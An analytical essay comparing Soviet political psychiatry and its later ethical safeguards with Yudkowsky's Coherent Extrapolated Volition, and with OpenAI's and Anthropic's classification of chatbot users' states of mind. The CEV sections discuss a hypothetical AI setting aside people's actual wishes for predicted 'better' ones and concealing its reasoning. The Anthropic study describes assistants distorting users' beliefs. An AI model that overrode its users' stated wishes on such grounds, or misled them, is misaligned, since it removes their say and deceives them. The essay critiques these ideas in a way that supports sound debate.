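The association adopted his code in Honolulu in 1977 as the Declaration of Hawaii. It required psychiatrists to respect patients' self-determination, obtain informed consent and keep confidences. Compulsory treatment needed an independent check and had to stop once the reasons for it no longer applied. The declaration barred psychiatrists from taking part in compulsory treatment if the patient had no psychiatric illness.

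This last rule forbade the compulsory treatment of healthy people. It would not have troubled Snezhnevsky, who had attended one of the seminars that prepared the code, because he maintained that his patients were ill. In *Cold War Psychiatry, Extremism, and Expertise*, political scientist Heath-Kelly (2022) found from the archives of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists that its ethics group had seen this weakness at once. The group called the draft "innocuous" and thought it could not deal with matters "covered by legal procedure", as Soviet commitments were. It feared that any code acceptable to both sides of the Cold War would be too bland to mean much.

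Independent review was more promising, since the first commission in Tashkent had found Grigorenko sane. But the authorities could order another examination in Moscow, and the court could believe that one instead. Richard Bonnie, quoted in Psychiatric News, says everyone now recognises that psychiatrists' power to detain needs "socially prescribed criteria" and "independent external review". American lawyers developed this idea partly in response to the Soviet cases, and Russia later wrote it into its law. Courts decided the cases of Mikhail Kosenko and Viktoria Petrova, so both formally had a review, but it could help them only if the judges were willing to rule against the state.

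In December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a set of principles for protecting people with mental illness. Principle 4 deals directly with political diagnosis, and several of its rules read like answers to the Soviet cases:

- **Standards.** A diagnosis must follow internationally accepted medical standards. This would exclude a purely Soviet concept, though the Health Ministry's edited version of the international classification made sluggish schizophrenia look accepted.
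- **Nonconformity.** Conflict with family or colleagues, or with a community's moral, political or religious values, must never be a determining factor. This covers Grigorenko, and also the Soviet employee whose boss wanted to be rid of him.
- **Past treatment.** Having been a patient before does not by itself justify a new diagnosis. In 1969 the Serbsky doctors treated Grigorenko's new protests as a relapse of the illness they had diagnosed in 1964.

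Principle 4 is stricter than the DSM because it has no explicit exception for deviance that comes from a dysfunction. But a doctor could still say that a patient's politics only contributed to the diagnosis and that his emotional coldness determined it. A tribunal would then have to look for evidence of the coldness. The principles are also not a treaty, so a patient could not enforce them directly against a government that ignored them.

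### Best interests, will and preferences

The 1991 principles still allowed doctors to treat some patients against their will, if an independent authority agreed that the treatment was in the best interest of the patient's health. In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which covers people with long-term mental illness. Under Article 12, measures affecting a person's legal capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2014 that this standard replaces best interests. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of what they would want.

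The committee also thinks that governments may not detain people because of a mental disability, even when those people are also considered dangerous. On this reading, the special psychiatric hospitals would have been illegal whether or not Grigorenko was ill. He would not have had to prove his sanity, which makes this the strongest protection of any of these rules. But it would also prevent a doctor from stopping the manic woman who wants to give away her savings. Several governments, including Canada's and Australia's, declared when they ratified the convention that they could keep some forms of substitute decision-making or compulsory treatment.

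The treaty does not specify what to do if a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler defines the will as a person's settled commitments and a preference as what they want at the moment. The manic woman has saved for years for her children's education, but this week she wants to give the money to strangers. Szmukler argues that others may then act on her will, which would justify some compulsory treatment without appealing to her best interests. His opponents reply that someone has to decide which wish is really hers, and if that person is a psychiatrist, he regains much of his old power.

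Grigorenko would do fairly well under Szmukler's test. He called publicly for political reform in 1961 and was still protesting eight years later, after losing his rank, his pension and his freedom, so it is hard to call his wish a passing preference. But he had spent most of his life as a loyal officer, and Soviet doctors, who regarded a change of personality as a sign of schizophrenia, could have said that the loyal officer was the real Grigorenko.

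If the woman is glad after she recovers that somebody stopped her, that is some evidence that they understood her will, provided her freedom does not depend on saying so. A political patient had to renounce his beliefs to get out, so his agreement was not evidence of what he wanted. A person can avoid this difficulty by writing down in advance how she wants others to treat her if she becomes ill, though few people would think to write such a statement about their politics.

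### Censure, withdrawal and return

At first the World Psychiatric Association preferred discussion to condemnation. It took no action on the files Vladimir Bukovsky sent abroad in 1971, saying its constitution did not allow it to pursue complaints against member societies. In October 1973, after a symposium on schizophrenia in the Caucasus, thirteen Western participants accepted an invitation to the Serbsky Institute. They looked at the records of six well-known dissidents and helped examine one person, whom their hosts presented as a typical case. They reached no clear verdict, but Soviet propaganda claimed they had confirmed the diagnoses.

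*Politicization of psychiatry* defends the association's caution. Its officers had heard only one side and worried that a break would end joint research, and some West German psychiatrists felt their profession's Nazi past gave them no right to go first. These were respectable reasons to ask questions in 1971, but they were weaker by 1973 because Western psychiatrists had had two years to read the contradictory reports on Grigorenko.

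The Honolulu congress that adopted the code of ethics also passed a resolution condemning the political abuse of psychiatry and naming the Soviet Union (Psychiatric News, *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry*, 2016). The resolution gave campaigners an official judgment to cite but did not stop the abuse. Four years later, a Soviet court sent Anatoly Koryagin to a labour camp after he examined dissidents and found them healthy.

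In 1978 the Royal College of Psychiatrists set up a Special Committee on the Political Abuse of Psychiatry, which wrote letters on behalf of detained people and later found work for some of the Soviet psychiatrists who had spoken out. The college also demanded answers from Snezhnevsky, a corresponding fellow. Snezhnevsky accused the college of using mentally ill patients for political purposes and resigned before it could expel him. In December 1981 two of its members asked a Soviet diplomat in London to let a Western psychiatrist examine a patient. The diplomat compared this to sending Russian educationalists to inspect British schools.

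The Soviet society left the World Psychiatric Association early in 1983, five months before the next congress, at which point enough national societies seemed ready to suspend it. Many of its critics were dismayed. Walter Reich, the American psychiatrist who had arranged Grigorenko's examination, had opposed expulsion because the association was a place to confront Soviet psychiatrists. They now had no reason to listen to criticism or receive visitors. Sidney Levine, a member of the British committee, was pleased at first but then admitted to "frustration". The association and the college spent years trying to bring the Soviet society back.

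Van Voren thinks the drive for expulsion worked, because loss of face did much to end the abuse. He adds that ordinary Soviet psychiatrists lost nothing, since they had never had access to the association. That point is convincing and weakens Reich's case, because those who attended its meetings were mostly leaders who already knew what foreigners thought. It is harder to establish that loss of face did much to end the abuse, because Soviet hospitals were still admitting healthy dissidents in 1987 and 1988, four or five years after the withdrawal, and by then Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting better relations with the West.

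Engagement and isolation probably worked together. Talking to Soviet psychiatrists had achieved little before 1977, and isolating them achieved little while the Kremlin did not care about it. Once a Soviet government wanted respect abroad, it had a reason to seek readmission. In 1989 it let the American team in, and the association readmitted the Soviet society that October, after the society conceded that abuse had occurred. Because the return was conditional, the association could still threaten to reverse it. The Soviet Union broke up two years later, so nobody can tell how well that threat would have worked against a government that changed its mind.

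Van Voren now recommends the opposite approach of offering doctors training, contacts and translations, since governments can no longer cut them off from the world as completely as the Soviet Union did. He estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of ordinary Russian psychiatrists know no foreign language. Their leaders can therefore keep telling them that sluggish schizophrenia is an accepted diagnosis abroad.

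### Extremists at home

The British campaigners were also uneasy about their own country's conduct. In August 1971 the British Army interned suspected members of the Irish Republican Army in Northern Ireland and subjected twelve of them to hooding and sensory deprivation during interrogation. A government committee later recommended that a psychiatrist attend such sessions to advise when the questioning was going too far. Thomas Bewley, who proposed an ethics committee at the Royal College in 1973, told his colleagues they would lose credibility abroad unless they looked at Britain too.

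British psychiatrists investigated and criticised scandals at home, but Heath-Kelly notes that they reserved the phrase "political abuse of psychiatry" for the Soviet Union. They treated the British cases as malpractice by individuals. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had campaigned against political abuse for six years before it defined the term in 1984, and it did so only because a human rights institute asked. It defined political abuse as the improper use of psychiatry to label normal people as mentally disordered, or the improper use of psychiatric techniques and facilities, for political or religious repression. It sent cases of individual malpractice to a different committee.

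She argues that the campaign helped Western psychiatrists present their own science as impartial, and that by blaming Soviet politics they avoided asking whether diagnosis itself could be at fault. Her evidence supports the charge of a double standard. The second half of the college's definition could apply to a psychiatrist who helps manage a harsh interrogation. An official committee had recommended that role for psychiatrists in general, so the problem was not limited to one doctor's lapse.

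She goes too far in suggesting that the Soviet cases differed from the British ones only in scale and organisation. The internees suffered a serious wrong, but nobody told them that their wish for a united Ireland was a symptom. Western psychiatrists as a whole did not ignore Soviet theories of schizophrenia, either. The committee's minutes may not discuss them, but John Wing did in 1974, and Merskey and Shafran did in 1986.

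In Britain in 1974, a doctor responsible for prisoners on hunger strike asked the college whether he should force-feed them. He wrote that they were not psychotic but had "a particular fanatical motivation which blocks normal reasoning". This came close to a diagnosis, though he named no illness. Dr Topp, replying for the college, told doctors to find out why a prisoner was refusing food. They should feed him if the cause was psychological distress, but respect the protest if he was refusing on principle.

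Heath-Kelly sees the line between dissent and illness blurring again in Prevent, the British government's programme against radicalisation. Psychiatrists now receive official training in counter-extremism and are expected to refer patients to the programme where necessary. She concludes that the authority to diagnose a political opponent as mentally unwell has become an "unquestioned facet" of psychiatric expertise. "Unquestioned" is too strong, because the Royal College has publicly raised problems with Prevent. A referral is also not a diagnosis. But a doctor who refers a patient has to judge whether the patient's opinions are a warning sign, and the DSM's clause does not help with that judgment because it covers only what may be called a disorder.

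## Coherent extrapolated volition and the wishes it would set aside

The rules that psychiatry adopted limit what a doctor may call a disorder, but they don't stop anyone from setting a wish aside on other grounds, such as that the person would not have it in a better state of mind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed that a future AI far more capable than people set wishes aside in this way for all of humanity. The AI's goal would be to work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that. Yudkowsky did not want its programmers to write their own moral principles into it, because they could easily be wrong and had no special right to decide for everyone else.

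Nobody has built an AI that runs on coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky intended it only as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, and he wrote that he might scrap the idea within a year. But he described in some detail how an AI might conclude that a person's present wish is not what that person really wants, a step that philosophers had long argued about.

### The parts of the formula

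Yudkowsky begins with a man, Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A does as he asked without helping him.

CEV would treat everyone's wishes in this way. The AI would model each person's mind, predict how the person's wishes would change under a series of improvements, and act where the resulting wishes agreed. Yudkowsky put the improvements, and the rules for combining the results, into one sentence with eight parts:

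| Part of the formula | What it means |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B. |
| Thought faster | Someone who plans to reach a banana with ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds an easier way. |
| Were more the people we wished we were | The AI takes into account which traits people would like to gain or lose. |
| Had grown up farther together | The AI models people influencing one another, rather than each deciding alone. |
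| Converges rather than diverges | Where the AI cannot predict what people would decide, it leaves the options open. |
| Cohere rather than interfere | The AI acts on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. |
| Extrapolated as we wish | People's own wishes settle which of their desires the AI should consider. |
| Interpreted as we wish | The system can rewrite or replace itself. |

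Knowing more and thinking faster correct mistakes that other people can often check. For example, anyone who doubts that the diamond is in box B can open the box. The third part changes what a person cares about, and Yudkowsky explains it with a darker example.

Fred has now decided to murder a man called Steve. He says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented this reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that will grow stronger as he gets older. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, this Fred rejects the murder and is horrified that he ever wanted it. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

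The harm to Steve is reason enough to refuse Fred's wish. Yudkowsky says he would refuse it in any case and only wants to know whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred. But his reasoning does not depend on the harm, and it would discount any wish that comes from a trait the person would rather not have.

Suppose instead that Fred wants a minister dismissed for taking bribes, and the AI finds that Fred hates the minister. Fred's motive may be as bad as it was in Steve's case, but the minister may still be taking bribes. If so, the AI would know, and a less hateful Fred might want the dismissal for that reason alone. But if that Fred didn't care enough to complain, the AI would drop a sound complaint because the real Fred made it out of hatred.

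### Safeguards, and how firm they are

Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and their extrapolated wish by how hard the wish would be to explain to them. At a short distance, they would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after much education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He places Fred's change of heart about Steve at a medium distance.

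He thinks that people helping their friends should keep to short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He does not hold the AI to this rule. An AI that obeyed every instruction could carry out a wish that kills the person who made it, and Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him. For an AI he suggests other precautions:

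- The AI would need agreement among many people, and strong or settled wishes would count for more than confused ones. A clear, strong preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent.
- It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.
- If it could not predict people's wishes well enough, it would leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down.
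- It would choose a few general rules for the world rather than manage individual lives.
- A person he calls the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted, and answer yes or no.

These precautions are tentative. Two days after writing the rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design, and made them optional. He treated the preference for a few general rules as optional too. He was also unsure whether the system would need a Last Judge. A Last Judge would give only a single yes or no, and so could stop a disastrous outcome but could not report that the AI had left out one group's wishes.

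Relying on agreement can also both help and harm dissenters, who are usually few. It would keep an AI from imposing one eccentric's plan on everybody. But if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent or make them selfish too, which Yudkowsky calls "a real possibility". He expects a later version of the system to include a bill of rights, but refuses to write one into the first version. He says that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them on everybody would amount to taking over the world.

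The rule about prevention would help dissenters who want the AI to prevent something more than those who want it to bring something about. A wish for the police to stop jailing petitioners would need less support than a wish for a new kind of parliament, which would need broad support.

People could still object once the system was running, and Yudkowsky promises that "if we scream, the rules change". But he also says that a good future is bound to horrify people alive today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. An objection might therefore mean that something had gone wrong, or only that people had not yet come to accept a good change. When a correspondent asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the result, Yudkowsky replied that arguing with one's own extrapolated volition would be silly and even harmful, because one would be inventing arguments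 against a good answer. A Soviet psychiatrist could have said much the same about a patient's lack of insight. Unlike the psychiatrist, Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation may be wrong, that it has no moral authority, and that nobody has to change their opinion to suit it.

### Real selves and improved selves

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more modest test in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. Despite the name, nobody treats the person, and Brandt excluded the influence of rewards and punishments. His test resembles the first part of CEV's formula but has no counterpart to the part about self-ideals. Grigorenko's wish for reform would have done well on Brandt's test, since he had years to reflect on the harm it brought him. A recantation that a patient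 made to get out of hospital would not have passed.

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, describes how a theory of better selves can become an excuse for tyranny. Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good may sometimes be justified, for example to protect public health, and that they may later see that they were ignorant. But he objects to claiming that they already want what the ruler is forcing on them because their "real" self wants it. A ruler who believes this can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and even torture people in the name of their real selves. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

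The language of real selves came from philosophers who used it to explain what freedom was, not from tyrants. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner traces Berlin's wording almost word for word to the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who had relied on T. H. Green.

Saying that Fred wants box B comes close to the step Berlin attacks, but it is harmless because Fred did want the diamond. Berlin's objection applies better to Yudkowsky's larger claim that CEV has the advantage of never handing humanity's destiny to an outside god, because the AI would be acting on humanity's own volition. Berlin would answer that the AI still overrules anyone who objects to the result, and that calling the result their own volition makes this harder to see. It also lets the AI avoid giving them a reason, which it would owe them if it admitted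 to overruling them.

C. S. Lewis had raised a similar worry in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), which argued against treating crime as an illness and punishment as its cure. A sentence that has to be deserved has a limit, and any citizen can say that it is too harsh. But a prisoner who is being cured is held until the experts decide he has recovered, which he may learn to fake, and only other experts can criticise the treatment. Lewis thought that sincere healers might be worse than greedy tyrants, because they would torment people "without end, for they do so with the approval of their own conscience". He imagined a government that regarded Christianity as a neurosis and sent Christians to "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound". About a decade later, the Soviet authorities began to hospitalise dissidents systematically.

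Lewis overstates his case, because someone can want prisons to reform people and still insist on a maximum sentence. But his question about who decides when a cure is complete applies to CEV. Yudkowsky expects the system to give way gradually to direct voting, once people know enough and are wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. Until then, a person's vote would count fully only where it agreed with the extrapolation. This resembles a hospital that discharges patients once they share the doctors' view, though people might come to agree simply by learning what the AI had assumed they would learn. But a well-informed person who still disagreed would have no obvious way to show that the prediction was wrong rather than his judgment.

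### A dissident who wants to be less quarrelsome

Pavel, an imaginary Soviet schoolteacher, collects signatures for free elections. Doctors diagnose him with delusions of reformism, and a court sends him to a special psychiatric hospital. After four years he renounces his views, and the doctors record this as recovery and release him. He comes home irritable and quarrels with his wife and neighbours. Although nobody is watching him any more, he sincerely wants to be a less quarrelsome man and thinks of the petition as his worst quarrel.

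Pavel's sincerity does not prove that the hospital was right. Berlin describes how a man threatened by a tyrant can protect himself by ceasing to want whatever the tyrant can take away. He compares this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. Pavel no longer suffers from the lack of elections because he no longer wants them.

An AI that treated Pavel as Yudkowsky treats Fred would look for the source of the petition and find that Pavel was angry with officials when he wrote it. It would also find that he increasingly wants to be less quarrelsome. It would then model a calmer Pavel, who would not have written the petition and is embarrassed by the Pavel who did. The AI would exclude the wish for elections from Pavel's volition by the same reasoning that excluded the murder from Fred's.

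Other parts of the formula might save it. If Pavel knew more, he would know that his diagnosis had no medical basis and that many of his neighbours had agreed with him but were afraid to sign. If he thought faster, he might notice that "quarrelsome" covers both shouting at his wife and disagreeing with the government, and that he could stop shouting at her and still disagree with the government. He might also decide that his volition should not count an ideal he had learned in a locked ward.

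The result therefore depends on the order of the AI's changes. If it gives Pavel the facts first and then asks what kind of man he wants to be, he may say he wants to be kinder at home and to keep collecting signatures. If it makes him less quarrelsome first, he may hear the same facts calmly and do nothing. Yudkowsky knows that order matters and would let the system try a second one if the first produced no agreement. He does not say whether the AI should correct a self-ideal before using it, but he does say it should ask early on which desires a person wants to include. If it asked Pavel as he is now, he would tell it to leave out the elections.

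If Pavel had come home still wanting elections but ashamed of wanting them, the AI would have had another reason to give his wish little weight. Yudkowsky would let muddled opposition count for less, and a man who wants something but wishes he didn't is muddled. The police could then reduce the weight of a wish just by making people ashamed of it.

A distinction from medical ethics helps separate what the hospital did to Pavel from what CEV would do. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) asks whose standard is being applied when someone overrides a person's wish for that person's own good. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, because society considers such beliefs mistaken, applies an external standard. Soviet doctors did the same when they measured Pavel against a loyal citizen. An override is easier to justify if the standard comes from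 the person's own values.

In Ben-Moshe's example of the internal kind, Mr. R., a 42-year-old man, breaks his neck in a fall from a horse. He is paralysed and needs a ventilator. A few days later he tells his wife that he wants it disconnected, although he had told her two years earlier that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the shock has cut him off from his long-held values, so the doctors should refuse for now.

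Ben-Moshe's second requirement is that the person be able to come to accept the standard by thinking it over, rather than through a blow to the head or some other change that bypasses reason. Four years in a special hospital plainly fail this requirement. It is less clear whether CEV's treatment of Fred does, since the AI models a Fred with less hatred rather than persuading him to give it up. Fred could perhaps get there by argument, because he already believes that hatred is no reason to kill. But a person who has lost a strong feeling will often stop wanting what it made him want, whether or not the wish was sound. Leonid Plyushch lost his interest in politics on haloperidol, and his opinion in that state would have been a poor guide to whether his earlier views were worth keeping.

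Like Mr. R., Pavel formed his new wish after an injury, and it conflicts with one he held before. Ben-Moshe uses "true self" to mean a person's settled values. On that view, a helper should distrust Pavel's wish for quiet and protect his wish for elections. But Ben-Moshe also describes an ideal self, which a person could become by making his values more consistent. Pavel cannot easily avoid all quarrels while organising petitions, so he could become more consistent by giving up politics. A helper could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Pavel depending on whether he went by the true self or the ideal self. CEV's clause about who we wish we were is closer to the ideal self.

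No one can also insist forever that Pavel's wish for quiet is not his own. Ben-Moshe says that if Mr. R. discusses his situation at length and still prefers to die, his doctors should accept that, because further appeals to his true self may be "mere bluff". Likewise, if Pavel knows all the facts, has years to reflect and still wants a quiet life, his old friends should not claim that the real Pavel wants elections.

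### The argument from precedent

The case against CEV from the history of psychiatry can be set out in six steps:

1. Cartwright and the Soviet psychiatrists gave some wishes less weight because of a judgment about the minds that produced them.
2. Even those who were sincere had trouble discovering their mistakes, because their standard of health already ruled out the wish, and they took the person's objections as further evidence of illness.
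3. CEV would also give some wishes less weight because of a judgment about minds.
4. CEV's standard can also rule out a wish in advance, and it also gives the person's objections little force.
5. A method with these two weaknesses will tend to set aside sound wishes, especially those of dissenters.
6. CEV would therefore tend to set aside sound wishes, especially those of dissenters.

The history supports the first two steps, and Fred's case supports the third. The fourth is the hardest to defend, because the standard in CEV comes from the person, while Cartwright took his from the slaveholder's reading of the Bible. A woman who ran away from a Louisiana plantation in 1851 need not have had any ideal that required her to obey an owner, so an AI extrapolating her wishes would have had no reason to remove her wish to escape.

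Coherent extrapolated volition might well have removed a slave owner's wish to keep his slaves. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go far enough to discover which normal practices people will later regard as crimes, and slavery is his example of a practice that once seemed harmless. A planter who wished to be just might have wanted to free his slaves once he had learned more and become more just. The diagnosis of drapetomania, which treated a slave's wish to escape as an illness, could only count against the slave. Extrapolation is less likely to serve the people in charge because it can also correct their wishes.

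This reply is much weaker in Pavel's case, because the hospital gave him the ideal that now counts against his wish. People often take their ideals from those with power over them. The patients diagnosed with ego-dystonic homosexuality had also learned from others to wish they were different. An AI could rely only on these patients' own ideals and still reach the conclusion that society wanted. The fourth step therefore holds where an authority has already shaped what people wish they were.

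Yudkowsky could also answer that an AI would have better evidence than any psychiatrist, because it would find Fred's hatred by examining his mind rather than inferring it from his wish to kill Steve. He treats what an improved person would want as a question of fact. Even if an AI could learn enough about people to answer that question, the answer would not show that the AI should follow the improved person's wishes instead of the actual person's. Snezhnevsky, for example, might have predicted correctly that a patient would lose interest in politics after treatment. Somebody must also choose which improvements to model and in what order, and Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points could lead to different results.

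The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the programmers who make these choices "noticeably reminiscent" of the "conditioners" in Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a small group with the power to decide what all later generations will value. Carlsmith considers much of Lewis's argument sloppy, and unlike the conditioners, Yudkowsky's programmers want to hand the decision to humanity. But Carlsmith notes that CEV would hand it only to the people alive at the time.

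CEV also confines nobody. Pavel would not lose four years, and no one would inject him with anything. If the AI only chose a few general rules, he could go on collecting signatures. Most of what made Soviet psychiatry cruel has no counterpart here, so the argument cannot show that CEV would be as bad. But Pavel would lose his say in choosing the rules, which is a smaller injury but harder to discover. Grigorenko knew that he was in a hospital, and so did his friends, who told people abroad. Pavel might never learn that the AI had excluded his wish for elections, because Yudkowsky thinks that seeing the system's reasoning would harm people.

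### A right to reject the extrapolation

One remedy would be to show people the wishes the AI attributes to them and let them refuse. This would hold the AI to the rule Yudkowsky accepts among friends, under which Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter.

Christian Rovner, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's, worried that CEV could coerce individuals. If a minority believed in a right, he wanted that belief to give them power over themselves but not over everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this would settle one of the largest moral questions in advance. He argued that a system that starts with collective choice could later hand decisions to individuals, but one that starts with individual choice could never switch to collective choice. He conceded that if people do have such a right, his design is wrong.

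Thomas Cederborg, a critic of later versions of CEV, has argued for a related protection under which each person would have meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences about that person. This is meant mainly to protect people from what others want done to them. A right to reject one's own extrapolation would also protect people from a mistaken or presumptuous account of what they themselves want.

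A right to reject one's own extrapolation would have drawbacks, which depend largely on what the AI does after a refusal. If it went back to the person's present wishes, people who dislike being corrected would gain influence at the expense of people willing to question themselves. Suppose 55 of 100 villagers want to expel a family, and 20 of those 55 wish they were kinder and would change their minds if they were. After extrapolation, the plan fails by 35 to 65. If all 20 reject their extrapolations, it passes by 55 to 45. A rule against harming the family would protect it more reliably, without requiring anyone to judge the villagers' minds.

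If the AI instead ignored anyone who refused, a dissenter would have to accept its account of him or lose his vote. The AI could also try again until he accepted the result, but an AI that could predict people so well might also be very good at finding a version he would accept.

People would also have to understand what they were rejecting. The wishes Yudkowsky calls medium-distance take long education and argument to explain, and those he calls long-distance make no sense to the person. A right to refuse would therefore keep the AI close to what people already think, and might have kept an AI extrapolating people's wishes in 1800 from condemning slavery. Infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease could not use the right, so someone else would have to use it for them.

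As Ben-Moshe suggests for Mr. R., the AI could reduce some of these drawbacks by counting a refusal only after the person had heard the explanation and had time to think. Grigorenko would have benefited from that rule because he listened to his doctors for years and went on disagreeing.

Pavel would not benefit, because he agrees with the extrapolation. If the AI showed him a calm man with no interest in elections, he would say that this was who he wanted to be. To protect his old wish, the AI would have to distrust an ideal he sincerely holds, on the grounds that he acquired it under threat. It would then be discounting a wish because of how his mind came to produce it.

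## Chat assistants that classify their users' states of mind

Coherent extrapolated volition is only a proposal, but companies already use AI to judge people's states of mind. OpenAI checks what people type to ChatGPT for signs of psychosis, suicidal intent and dependence, and changes how ChatGPT responds when it finds them. Anthropic has rated conversations with its assistant, Claude, for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions.

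### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often possible signs of trouble appear:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users. That would mean about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million fell into each of the other two groups, though some people were in more than one group.

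To get these rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and searched real conversations for matches. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's responses or advised on the approach, but the company does not report that any of them examined a user. The 0.07 per cent are therefore people whose messages resembled a description of psychosis or mania, and some of them will have been well. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

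When ChatGPT detects such signs, it is supposed to calm the conversation, avoid agreeing with unfounded beliefs, and suggest a helpline, a professional or a friend. OpenAI also moves some conversations to a different model, so someone who has chosen one model may get a reply from another. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began with conversations that showed signs of acute distress, sending them to models that reason at length before answering.

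OpenAI published an example of the answers it wants ChatGPT to give. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT tells him that nothing outside him can steal or insert thoughts, and that feeling targeted does not mean he is being targeted. It offers calming exercises and asks whether he would talk to a doctor or someone he trusts.

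The first statement is safe to make without investigating, because no aircraft can put a thought in anyone's head. The second is less safe in general, because people sometimes have enemies who watch them. Here, though, the belief about inserted thoughts is separate evidence of illness, like the manic woman's week without sleep. A Chinese petitioner who wrote only that local officials were having her followed would offer no such evidence. ChatGPT could not check her story, so a good answer would leave open whether she was right.

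OpenAI reports that its automated grader tested the updated GPT-5 model on more than a thousand difficult conversations about mental health and found that it behaved as desired 92 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent for the version released in August 2025. But the grader measured how well the model followed OpenAI's own guide, not whether users were better off afterwards. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time when judging ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for how often they would agree that a user was ill.

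OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", limited to self-harm and harm to others, to help ChatGPT detect risks that become clear only over time. A person planning suicide may never say so in a single message, which is a good reason to look at several. But a mistaken judgment recorded in a summary could affect later answers, much as an old diagnosis in a Soviet patient's file influenced later doctors.

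### How Anthropic rated a million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment": false beliefs about the world, value judgments that aren't really the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind. For example, they count this potential when a user sends romantic messages written by Claude without changing them, whether the messages express him badly or exactly as he wishes.

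A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. It also rated four conditions that might increase the danger: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

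To check the ratings, one person read 50 conversations and rated each on all seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each scale has only four levels and a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The comparison shows only that the model and a person applied the same written rules in much the same way. Two psychiatrists trained by Snezhnevsky could have agreed just as closely on a wrong diagnosis. Nobody asked the users whether they had been misled, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

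Some of the study's ratings were false alarms. One scale was supposed to identify users who submitted to Claude's authority, but the second most common pattern it picked up was users who made Claude submit to them, for instance by having it call them "Master". The vulnerability scale flagged people who were writing long stories about characters in crisis. Only two of these people mentioned distress of their own, and only briefly. These mistakes did not harm the users, because the study only produced statistics. An assistant that acted on the same ratings might interrupt a novelist with a helpline number.

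The rules treat a user's objections very differently from how the Serbsky Institute treated Grigorenko's. A user who disagrees with Claude, questions it or offers evidence against it usually gets a lower rating for distortion, since he is evidently still thinking for himself. The exception is someone who asks "are you sure?" and then accepts bolder and bolder claims. Under the rules, Claude also bears more of the blame than the user. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information while the user rarely or never resists.

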